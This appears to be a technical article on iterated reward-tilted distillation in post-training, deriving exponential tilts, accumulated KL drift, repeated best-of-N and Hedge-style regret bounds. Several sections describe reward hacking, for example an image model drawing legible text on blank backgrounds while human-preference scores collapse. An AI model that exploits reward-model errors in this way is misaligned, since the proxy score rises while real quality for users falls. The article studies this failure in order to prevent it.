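# Iterated reward-tilted distillation and when it exploits the reward model

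## What iterated reward-tilted distillation is

Iterated reward-tilted distillation is a method for improving a generative model, such as a language model. The model produces several outputs for each of many prompts, a second model scores them, and developers train the first model to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones more often. The updated model then produces the next batch, and the cycle repeats. Developers have used versions of this method to train chat models, reasoning models, and generators of images and molecules. The method is part of post-training, the stage in which developers take a model that can already predict text or images and adapt it to a purpose.

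A scoring model only approximates the quality its developers care about. Each round raises the probability of high-scoring outputs, including those scored too high by mistake, so after enough rounds the score can keep rising while the outputs get worse.

### The policy and the reward model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For most purposes, one can therefore treat the model as a single distribution over complete responses, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) do in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Such a distribution is called a policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. Strictly, a policy maps each prompt to a distribution over responses, which is how Huang, Jiang and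 colleagues (2026) define it in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. In what follows, the prompt is fixed and omitted from the notation. We write π(y) for the probability that policy π gives to response y, and π_0 for the policy before the first round.

The scores usually come from a reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is easier than writing a good response themselves. To turn choices into numbers, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

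P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = exp(r(y_1)) / [exp(r(y_1)) + exp(r(y_2))].

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network so that the formula gives high probability to the choices that labellers made. The network is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

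The output of this network, r̂(y), is the proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, r*(y), which nobody can observe directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) calls the difference r* − r̂ the proxy gap. It defines reward hacking as what happens when training shifts probability toward outputs that raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward.

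The gap is not always small. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on a public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and it agreed with the labellers in about 75% of validation cases. Some of the disagreement is noise in the labels, since people differ too. Korbak and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. The rest is error in the reward model, which a training loop may exploit.

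### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The loop needs a measure of distance between policies, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_0) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_0(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses and the logarithm is natural, so that the unit is the nat. Suppose only two responses are possible, A and B, and the starting policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A new policy gives A 0.73 and B 0.27. The divergence is then 0.73 × log(0.73/0.5) + 0.27 × log(0.27/0.5), or about 0.11 nats. A policy that always answers A lies log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the start.

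KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two policies in the first case gives 0.12 instead of 0.11, and in other cases the difference can be enormous. If π gives any probability to a response that π_0 could never produce, KL(π ‖ π_0) is infinite. If π instead puts all its probability on a response that π_0 produces once in a million tries, KL(π ‖ π_0) is only 13.8 nats.

### Deriving the tilt

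Suppose a developer wants a policy with a high expected proxy reward that stays near π_0. This amounts to maximising

J(π) = Σ π(y) r̂(y) − b × KL(π ‖ π_0),

where b > 0 is the price of each nat of movement. Without the KL term, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this outcome distribution collapse, and they point out that it would follow even from a perfect reward.

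To find the maximiser, define a new policy by multiplying every probability by an exponential of the reward and renormalising:

π_1(y) = π_0(y) exp(r̂(y)/b) / Z, with Z = Σ π_0(y) exp(r̂(y)/b).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂(y) = b log[π_1(y)/π_0(y)] + b log Z. Put this expression in place of r̂ in J, and the terms containing π_0 cancel:

J(π) = b log Z − b × KL(π ‖ π_1).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π_1 is the unique maximiser. This distribution is the exponential tilt, often written π(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(r̂(y)/b).

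In the two-response example above, suppose A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and b = 1. The tilt multiplies the weight of A by e, about 2.72, and renormalising gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the same policy as before. Its value of J is 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. Leaving the policy unchanged would give 0.50, and always answering A would give 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. Lowering b to 0.25 reduces the penalty for moving, and the optimum then gives A a probability of 98%. The step size of the round is η = 1/b, so a smaller b means a larger step.

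### Why the tilted policy needs training

Drawing a response from π_1 is hard, even though its formula is easy to write down. The normaliser Z is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 strings of 100 tokens. The model also can't tilt its next-token probabilities one by one, because the reward arrives only when the response is complete. The correct probability for the next token is the old one multiplied by the average of exp(r̂/b) over all the ways the response might continue from there, then renormalised. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, call the exact update computationally infeasible for this reason.

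Rejection sampling produces exact samples from π_1 without needing Z. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which draws a response y from π_0 and keeps it with probability exp((r̂(y) − r_max)/b), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward. This is wasteful when typical responses score far below r_max. If they score 10b below it, the method keeps about one in 22,000.

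Distillation moves this cost from use to training. In general it means training a model to reproduce the outputs or probabilities of some target distribution, and here the target is the tilt. The simplest form is imitation. Draw K responses from the current model, give response i the weight

w_i = exp(η r̂(y_i)) / Σ_j exp(η r̂(y_j)),

and train the model to make the weighted sum of log-probabilities, Σ w_i log π(y_i), as large as possible. With many samples and a sufficiently flexible model, the result approaches π_1. At η = 0 the model merely imitates itself. As η grows, all the weight falls on the best response of the K, and the method becomes imitation of best-of-N, the practice of drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward.

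Imitation of this kind minimises KL(π_1 ‖ π), the divergence of the target from the trained model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) gives the argument for a pass-or-fail filter, and Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) give it for best-of-N in *BOND*. Reinforcement learning on J minimises the opposite divergence, KL(π ‖ π_1), as derived above. Both divergences have the same minimiser when the model can match the target perfectly. When it can't, imitation tends to spread probability too widely, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate it on a few high-scoring responses. Sessa and colleagues train on a mixture of the two divergences.

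Korbak and colleagues conclude from this separation of target and training that a run can fail either because the target was wrong or because training didn't reach it. More samples and a better optimiser help only with the second failure. If the reward is faulty, they bring the model closer to a faulty target.

### One round of the loop

Starting from the current policy π_t, one round runs as follows.

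1. Take a batch of prompts and draw K responses to each from π_t.
2. Score every response with the reward model r̂.
3. Within each prompt, compute the weights w_i with step size η, or simply keep the highest-scoring responses.
4. Train a copy of π_t on the weighted or selected responses. The result is π_{t+1}.
5. Put π_{t+1} in the place of π_t and return to step 1.

Step 5 makes the procedure iterated. Each round tilts the model produced by the previous round, so π_t is a moving reference and the tilts accumulate. None of the five steps refers back to the fixed starting model π_0, so some versions add an anchor penalty, a second KL term with its own strength β that pulls the model toward π_0.

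### Where the loop occurs

Reward-filtered fine-tuning follows the five steps almost exactly. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter language model generates K responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on the highest-ranked ones before the next stage begins. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) places this method in a family with expert iteration, which dates from 2017, and with several ways of teaching models to solve problems by training on their own solutions. Many members of the family replace the reward model with a check of the final answer and keep only the responses that pass, which is the limit of reward tilting as the step becomes very large. Some run only one round, but repetition does seem to matter. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares filtered fine-tuning with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores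 each response against others to the same prompt. A version of filtered fine-tuning that refreshed its samples three times closed part of the gap between the two methods.

Best-of-N distillation is also a tilt. Let F(y) be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. Ignoring ties, Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N multiplies the probability of y by a factor proportional to F(y)^(N−1). This is an exponential tilt with log F(y) as its reward and N − 1 as its step size. The tilt depends only on how the responses rank, so rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change it. Sessa and colleagues' practical algorithm repeatedly distils the better of two samples from a moving reference, and Google used it to train the open-weight Gemma 1.1 models.

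The loop is harder to recognise in online reinforcement learning, because the algorithm takes gradient steps on J and never forms an explicit set of selected responses. But developers begin a new round whenever they replace the reference in the KL term with the latest policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) introduces these resets because the KL term came to dominate the loss in long runs and updates shrank.

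Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training first drives that probability down to an exponentially small value, even as average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this. Under their assumptions, resetting the reference prevents it, because each round can stay short and heavily penalised while the sequence of rounds still reaches the optimum. The optimum here is the highest value of the reward being trained on, so reaching it is desirable only if that reward is worth maximising.

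The training method of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models is also a form of iterated reward-tilted distillation. It fits log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] to the reward by regression and approximates log Z with the average reward of the samples. Xu and colleagues show that this approximation is accurate for small steps. For larger steps, it changes the target by adding a penalty on big changes in probability.

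Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. In *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), Yu, Liao and colleagues form the teacher by showing the model additional context, such as a reference solution, that the student does not get. The target is the teacher's distribution tilted by a reward. The method uses no separate reward model, and the student learns from comparisons that treat the teacher's response as better than the student's. This is close to the iterated loop but not a pure case of it, because the student's samples refresh during training while the teacher stays fixed during optimisation.

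The derivation doesn't require text, so diffusion models, which generate an image or a molecule by removing noise in steps, can be tilted in the same way, although their output probabilities are harder to compute. Anil and colleagues apply a single round to images and molecules. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) approximate a single tilt by training a small network that adjusts the initial noise. In *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat the distillation for proteins, small molecules and regulatory DNA.

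The danger is also easy to see in images. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, with a text-recognition program supplying the reward. When the moving reference followed the model too quickly, the pictures collapsed into plain lettering on flat backgrounds. The program could still read the text, but the requested scene was gone. In the same study, DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference, raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.97, while the score from ImageReward, a model of human preference not used in training, fell from 0.87 to −0.81. When Zhu and colleagues slowed the reference down and added an anchor penalty, text accuracy reached only 0.92, but the ImageReward score stayed at 0.87.

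In both runs, the loop increased the reward it was given. The runs differed in how fast the reference moved and what held the model near its starting point. Anyone who runs such a loop needs to know which step sizes, penalties and stopping rules keep it from exploiting the reward model's errors, preferably before the outputs deteriorate.

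## How the tilt adds up over rounds

One round multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η r̂(y)) and renormalises. The next round does the same to the result. Zhu and colleagues derive where this sequence leads, assuming that the reward never changes and that every round reaches its exact optimum. Real training only approximates the second assumption, but the exact case can be solved completely.

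### Unrolling the recursion

Write one round as

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η r̂(y)) / Z_t,

where Z_t is the normaliser of that round. Now replace π_t with its own formula, then π_{t−1}, and so on back to the starting model. After T rounds,

π_T(y) = π_0(y) exp(ηT r̂(y)) / (Z_0 × Z_1 × … × Z_{T−1}).

The exponentials multiply, so their exponents add. The product of the normalisers doesn't depend on y, so it must equal the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, Z(λ) = Σ π_0(y) exp(λ r̂(y)), where λ = ηT. So T rounds amount to a single exponential tilt of the starting model by λ. If the step size varies between rounds, λ is the sum of the step sizes.

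Each round adds η × [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)] to the log-odds of y against y′, whatever those odds were before. In the earlier example, A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and both start at 50%. With η = 1, the probability of A rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98% over four rounds. A single round with b = 0.25 also reached 98%.

A training method can accumulate tilts without computing them. DiffusionNFT, the image method whose ImageReward score fell so much, adjusts the direction in which the model removes noise and never compares the probabilities of finished images. Zhu and colleagues show that, for a fixed reference, its optimum is an exponential tilt of that reference. Each time the method updates its reference, it adds to the tilt.

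### What a moving reference leaves unbounded

In every round the policy pays b = 1/η for each nat between itself and the current reference. Comparing the unrolled formula with the single-round optimum shows what this price amounts to in the end. After T rounds, π_T is the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) r̂(y) − (b/T) × KL(π ‖ π_0).

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) calls b/T the effective temperature. A penalty of 0.1 per nat effectively becomes 0.001 per nat after 100 rounds. The penalty restrains each round, but once the reference moves to the new policy, the distance already covered is no longer penalized. The penalty alone therefore doesn't limit the distance from π_0. With a fixed reference, extra rounds would change nothing, because every round would have the same optimum, π_1.

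The formula depends on the step size and the number of rounds only through their product. In the exact case, ten rounds at η = 0.1 produce the same policy as one round at η = 1, so halving the step size while doubling the number of rounds does not keep the final policy any closer to the starting one.

Small rounds are preferable in practice because a large tilt puts most of its weight on responses that π_0 rarely produces, so a batch drawn from π_0 may contain none of them. After a few small rounds, the policy produces these responses more often, and later batches include them. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection* makes this argument and also bounds the error from using a whole number of rounds. If T is the integer nearest to λ/η, no response's log-probability is off by more than η/2 times the range of the rewards. Repeated rounds can't produce a response whose starting probability is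 zero, because the tilt only multiplies existing probabilities.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the equivalence on a one-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts, with a larger reward model serving as the true reward. One run used a penalty of 0.3 and reset its reference every 200 steps, while the other used a penalty of 0.06 and never reset. Five exact rounds of the first should match the second, and the proxy rewards were roughly equal at the predicted point. But the true reward was significantly higher in the run with resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that gradient training takes, which the exact formula ignores. So the product ηT predicts the proxy reward fairly well here, but real updates with the same ηT can produce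 policies of different quality.

### Where the probability goes

As λ grows, the probability of a response that scores Δ below the maximum shrinks by a factor of exp(λΔ) relative to the top-scoring responses. In the limit, all the probability sits on the responses with the highest proxy reward, as Zhu and colleagues and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) both point out. Responses that tie for the top keep their original proportions.

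The unrolled formula also shows how large λ has to be. Let S be the set of top-scoring responses and π_0(S) their combined starting probability. The share of responses that score at least Δ below the maximum is then at most exp(−λΔ)/π_0(S). If π_0(S) is one in a million, a total tilt of about 18.4 is enough to reduce the share of responses at least one point below the maximum to about 1%.

The change can be abrupt. Suppose that one response in 10,000 has some unusual feature, and that the reward model scores these responses 3 points above all the others, which all score the same. With η = 0.5, the exact recursion gives these figures:

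| Rounds | Total tilt λ | Share with the feature | KL from π_0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 15% | 0.98 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 78% | 6.70 |
| 10 | 5 | 99.7% | 9.16 |

Someone who reads 100 samples after the third round will probably see the feature once or not at all. Four rounds later, it is in most of the outputs. The training did not change in between. The odds grew by a factor of 4.5 in every round, but they were too small to notice until near the end.

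### Averaging the reference

Many implementations update the reference as an exponential moving average instead of replacing it outright. The new reference weights are 1 − α times the old ones plus α times the current model's. Zhu and colleagues note that averaging weights doesn't reproduce the exact recursion, but it falls between keeping the reference fixed and replacing it, so the tilt accumulates more slowly than with full replacement.

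A simplified version shows how much averaging slows the growth of the tilt. Suppose the average applies to log-probabilities instead of weights, which is nearly the same when the two models are close. If the reference has total tilt ρ, exact training gives the model a tilt of ρ + η, and averaging then moves the reference to ρ + αη. The tilt still grows without limit, but by αη per update instead of η. With α = 0.02, 50 updates add as much tilt as one full replacement.

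This agrees with an experiment by Sessa and colleagues on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. Averaging with α = 0.02 at every step raised the reward as much as replacing the reference every 50 steps, but the averaged version stayed significantly closer to π_0 in KL, which the simplified recursion does not predict. Sessa and colleagues say that averaging reduces the variance of training. A slower reference delays a given total tilt but does not prevent it, which is why Zhu and colleagues paired theirs with an anchor penalty.

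### How far the policy moves

The distance from π_0 follows from the unrolled formula. Taking logarithms gives log[π_λ(y)/π_0(y)] = λ r̂(y) − log Z(λ), where π_λ is the policy at total tilt λ. Averaging over responses from π_λ turns the left side into a KL divergence:

KL(π_λ ‖ π_0) = λ E_λ[r̂] − log Z(λ).

Here E_λ[r̂] is the average proxy reward under π_λ. To see how the distance grows, differentiate. The derivative of log Z(λ) is E_λ[r̂], and the derivative of E_λ[r̂] is the variance of the proxy reward under the current policy, Var_λ(r̂). The two E_λ[r̂] terms cancel, which leaves

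d KL / dλ = λ Var_λ(r̂).

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves both identities and concludes that the KL divergence never falls as the tilt increases. *BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) uses the integrated form, in which the gain in proxy reward is the integral of the variance along the path and the KL divergence is the integral of λ times the variance.

For the first few rounds the variance usually stays near its starting value, σ². The proxy reward then rises by about λσ², in proportion to the number of rounds, while the distance grows as

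KL ≈ λ²σ²/2 = η²T²σ²/2.

Doubling the number of rounds doubles the gain and quadruples the distance. If the scores under π_0 follow a normal distribution, these formulas are exact at every λ, because tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its variance.

The quadratic growth makes per-round measurements misleading. With normally distributed scores, σ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each round moves the policy only 0.005 nats from its reference. Over 100 rounds these KL divergences sum to 0.5 nats, but the final policy is 50 nats from π_0. When every step points in the same direction, the total divergence is T times the sum, because KL divergences do not add along a path the way lengths do. The logged KL divergence to the moving reference would stay small and constant throughout such a run.

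Combining the two approximations gives a gain of σ√(2 KL). Korbak and colleagues note that earlier experiments found the reward rising in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that their own account does not explain this. The variance formula gives the relation directly, at least while the variance is steady. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that σ√(2 KL) is also an upper bound for any policy at that KL divergence from π_0, whatever algorithm produced it. The bound holds if the scores under π_0 have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ².

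If the scores have a maximum that π_0 can reach, the variance eventually shrinks toward zero as the policy concentrates on the set S of top-scoring responses, and the KL divergence levels off at −log π_0(S). In the two-response example, σ² is 0.25, so the quadratic formula gives 0.125 nats at λ = 1, close to the true 0.111. At λ = 4 it gives 2 nats, but the true value is 0.60 and the limit is 0.69.

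The variance can also rise first. In the table above, the rare feature contributes almost nothing to the variance at the start, and the quadratic formula predicts 0.0055 nats after seven rounds. The true figure is 6.70, more than a thousand times larger. A variance measured on samples from π_0 therefore gives a usable forecast only if π_0 has no rare group of responses with much higher scores.

### Repeated best-of-N

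Loops that keep the best of N samples also accumulate tilt, but at a different rate. Let F(y) again be the share of responses from π_0 that score no higher than y, and assume that no two responses tie. The best of N draws scores no higher than y only if all N do, which has probability F(y)^N. Distilling this best-of-N policy exactly and taking the best of N again gives a probability of (F(y)^N)^N = F(y)^(N²). Sessa and colleagues state the general rule that T rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to one round of best-of-N^T.

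This follows from the same recursion as the additive rule for exponential tilts, although it looks faster. Each round is the log-rank tilt of strength N − 1 described earlier, with ranks taken relative to the current policy. Each round also multiplies every response's log-rank by N, so relative to the original ranks, the rounds contribute strengths of N − 1, N(N − 1), N²(N − 1), and so on, which sum to N^T − 1 over T rounds.

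The distance is easiest to compute with n = N^T. If u is a response's rank among responses from π_0, as a fraction between 0 and 1, then best-of-n gives rank u the density n u^(n−1), where π_0 has density 1. The average of log u under the new density is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n), or log n − 1 + 1/n. Substituting n = N^T gives

KL = T log N − 1 + N^(−T).

Five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which is 5 × 1.386 − 1 + 0.001 = 5.93 nats from the starting policy. Each round moves the policy only 0.64 nats from that round's reference, and these distances sum to 3.18 nats. The loop draws 20 samples per prompt instead of 1,024, but it requires training the model five times.

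After the first round or two, the distance grows linearly in T rather than quadratically. Sessa and colleagues report a linear increase when they repeatedly distil best-of-2 on Gemma 7B. In a smaller experiment on summarising news articles, they also compared repeated best-of-2 and best-of-4 with single targets of best-of-4, 8 and 16. The reward levelled off with the single targets but kept rising with the repeated versions. All of them had essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence, as the equivalence predicts.

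Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when the scores are continuous and distinct, and an upper bound under much weaker conditions. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows how loose the bound can be. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can never move it more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, even when the formula gives 5.93. The paper also shows that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For best-of-1,024, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 nats requires δ to be under about one in 200 million. Long free-form answers can satisfy this, but one-word answers do not. Since n is multiplied by N every round, the error bound eventually becomes too large to be useful for any finite set of responses.

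### Counting the same evidence again

Korbak and colleagues also interpret the tilt as Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule updates a prior probability by multiplying it by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalising. In a single tilt, π_0 is the prior, exp(r̂(y)/b) is the likelihood and π_1 is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over several steps, and notes that the result was already known from work that treats control problems as inference.

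In iterated distillation, each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior. This is sound when every round brings a new observation. A fixed reward model provides none, so the second round multiplies its prior by the same factor as the first.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if A scores 1 point more than B, the reward model predicts that 73% of labellers will prefer A. One round at η = 1 multiplies the odds of A by e, which is the correct update after hearing one labeller, right 73% of the time, choose A. Five such rounds multiply the odds by 148, as if five of these labellers had independently chosen A, even though there was only one verdict. With smaller steps, each round counts a fraction of that verdict, so ten rounds at η = 0.1 count it once. On this reading, a total tilt of 1 takes the reward model's scores at face value, and a larger total gives them more weight than the formula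 justifies.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the KL penalty in similar terms. A strong penalty produces a modest update, while a weak one produces an update as if the evidence were certain. Because the effective penalty after T rounds is b/T, repeated modest updates move toward the update that certain evidence would produce. The fixed reward model also repeats the same mistakes each round, whereas independent labellers would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point relative to the alternatives, five rounds at η = 1 leave the odds of that response 148 times higher than five rounds with the true reward would.

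## What regret bounds guarantee about the reward being optimised

The loop uses the same update as Hedge, an algorithm that Freund and Schapire (1997) presented in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. Their motivating example is a gambler who splits a fixed stake among friends before every horse race and shifts money toward the friends who have been winning. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace the same idea through game theory, optimisation and machine learning, where researchers repeatedly rediscovered it. With exact training, the loop is a case of Hedge, so the theorems about Hedge apply to it. These theorems concern the proxy reward and hold however bad a proxy it is.

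### Matching Hedge to the loop

Hedge keeps a weight for each of several strategies. In every round it divides one unit among them in proportion to the weights, each strategy incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and Hedge multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss). Freund and Schapire assume nothing about where the losses come from, so an adversary may even choose them after seeing how Hedge divided the unit. The starting weights are also arbitrary, and Freund and Schapire compare them to a prior.

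| Hedge | Iterated distillation |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Response y |
| Starting weights | π_0(y) |
| Division of the unit in round t | π_t(y) |
| Loss | 1 − r̂(y) |
| Multiplier exp(−η × loss) | exp(η r̂(y)), up to a constant |
| Best strategy in hindsight | Comparison policy q |

The constant in the fifth row is exp(−η), which cancels when the probabilities are renormalised. If the reward model's scores span a range B instead of 1, dividing the scores by B and multiplying η by B leaves the update unchanged.

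The loop differs from Hedge in two ways. Hedge receives the loss of every strategy in every round, while the loop scores only the responses it samples. Hedge is also judged on its total loss over all rounds, because the gambler pays for every race, whereas a developer usually cares only about the last model.

### The bound when rewards may change

Let r̂_t be the reward in round t, with values between 0 and 1, and let q be any fixed policy. The regret against q is the reward lost by using π_0, π_1, …, π_{T−1} in turn instead of using q throughout:

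Regret(q) = Σ_t (E_q[r̂_t] − E_{π_t}[r̂_t]).

The standard result, in the form given by *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026), is

Regret(q) ≤ KL(q ‖ π_0)/η + ηT/8.

The proof follows the distance from q to the current policy. The update formula gives log[π_t(y)/π_{t+1}(y)] = log Z_t − η r̂_t(y). Averaging over responses from q turns the left side into a difference of KL divergences:

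KL(q ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(q ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η E_q[r̂_t].

The next step is an upper limit on log Z_t. As a function of η, it starts at zero with slope E_{π_t}[r̂_t], and its second derivative is the variance of the reward under a tilted version of π_t. A quantity between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so if its mean is μ, its variance is at most μ − μ², which never exceeds 1/4. Integrating twice gives

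log Z_t ≤ η E_{π_t}[r̂_t] + η²/8.

This is Hoeffding's lemma, and *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) proves it in the same way. Substituting it into the previous equation and rearranging gives

η (E_q[r̂_t] − E_{π_t}[r̂_t]) ≤ KL(q ‖ π_t) − KL(q ‖ π_{t+1}) + η²/8.

So if q earns noticeably more than the current policy, the update must bring the policy closer to q. Arora and colleagues give this as the reason the method works. Summing over the rounds cancels the intermediate divergences and leaves KL(q ‖ π_0) − KL(q ‖ π_T) + η²T/8. Dropping the negative term and dividing by η completes the proof. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) derives a similar bound by summing the logarithms of the normalisers, and its bound also covers infinitely many options.

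The first term, KL(q ‖ π_0)/η, accounts for the regret from moving from the starting policy to q, and it shrinks as the step size η grows. The second term, ηT/8, accounts for the regret from reacting too strongly to rewards that may be different in the next round, and it grows with η. Setting η = √(8 KL(q ‖ π_0)/T) minimises the sum and gives a total regret of at most √(T KL(q ‖ π_0)/2), so the bound on average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Freund and Schapire note that no algorithm can improve the square-root term by more than a constant factor in general.

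Suppose q always gives one particular response, and π_0 gives that response with probability one in a million. Then KL(q ‖ π_0) is 13.8 nats. Over 100 rounds, the best step size is about 1.05, and the average regret is at most 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes about 2,760 rounds and a smaller step size.

Many textbook versions start from equal weights on N options, which replaces the KL divergence with log N. For the 10^500 strings of 100 tokens mentioned earlier, log N is 1,151 nats. Pretraining reduces this to 13.8 nats for the response in the example. Freund and Schapire also prove a bound for sets of strategies, in which only the set's total starting weight matters. An answer that the model can phrase in a thousand ways therefore gets a tighter bound from the combined probability of those phrasings.

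### A stronger bound when the reward is fixed

If the reward never changes, there is a shorter proof of a stronger result. As shown above, π_T maximises ηT E_π[r̂] − KL(π ‖ π_0) over all policies. No policy q can do better on this objective, so

ηT E_{π_T}[r̂] − KL(π_T ‖ π_0) ≥ ηT E_q[r̂] − KL(q ‖ π_0).

Since KL(π_T ‖ π_0) is never negative, it follows that

E_q[r̂] − E_{π_T}[r̂] ≤ KL(q ‖ π_0)/(ηT).

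This bound applies to the last model, not to an average over rounds. It holds for any step size and shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. The ηT/8 term is gone because a large update on this round's reward does no harm when the next round's reward is the same.

The proof relies on the fact that repeatedly tilting the latest model is the same as tilting π_0 once by the total reward. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) calls the first procedure greedy and the second lazy, and points out that they coincide when the step size is constant and every distribution is allowed, but differ in general. A real network can represent only some distributions, so the two procedures can produce different models in practice.

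Suppose the earlier response with a starting probability of one in a million has the top score of 1. The bound guarantees that the average proxy reward is within 0.05 of the top score once the total tilt reaches about 276, and within 0.01 at about 1,382. With a step size of 1, the 0.05 guarantee takes 277 rounds.

Progress can be much faster than the bound guarantees. If every other response scores 0, the top response has 99.8% of the probability at a total tilt of 20, where the bound still allows a shortfall of 0.69. The bound is loose in this case because it must also hold when other responses score nearly as high as the top one. If every other response scores 0.958, for example, the actual shortfall at a total tilt of 276 is 0.038, not far below the 0.05 that the bound allows.

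### The same update in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers arrived at this update in a different way. Suppose the policy is a softmax policy, which has one adjustable number θ_y for each response y and sets π(y) proportional to exp(θ_y). Let A(y) = r̂(y) − E_π[r̂] be the advantage of a response, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to θ_y is π(y)A(y), so ordinary gradient ascent is slow to raise the probability of rare responses. For a response with probability one in a million, the derivative is one millionth of the advantage.

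The natural policy gradient removes this factor by multiplying the gradient by the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the distribution. A pseudoinverse is needed because adding a constant to every θ_y leaves the policy unchanged. For a softmax policy, the matrix turns any list of numbers A(y) into π(y)(A(y) − E_π[A]). The average advantage is zero, so the matrix turns the advantages into the gradient above, and the pseudoinverse turns the gradient back into the advantages, up to an added constant. A step of size η then adds ηA(y) to θ_y, which multiplies π(y) by exp(η r̂(y)) up to a constant factor.

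*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves this equivalence and identifies the resulting update as multiplicative weights. The proof covers tasks with many steps, where an action's advantage also includes later rewards. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same equivalence for tasks where later rewards count as much as early ones.

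In each round, policy mirror descent methods maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The update depends on the distance used in the penalty. If it is the KL divergence, each round maximises the objective J with the current policy as the reference, and the solution is the exponential tilt. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes the natural policy gradient in this form.

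*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a similar bound for tasks with many steps. If the starting policy is uniform, the policy after T updates falls short of the optimum by at most log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T) for any step size η, where |A| is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor per step. The first term is the fixed-reward bound with log|A| in place of the KL divergence.

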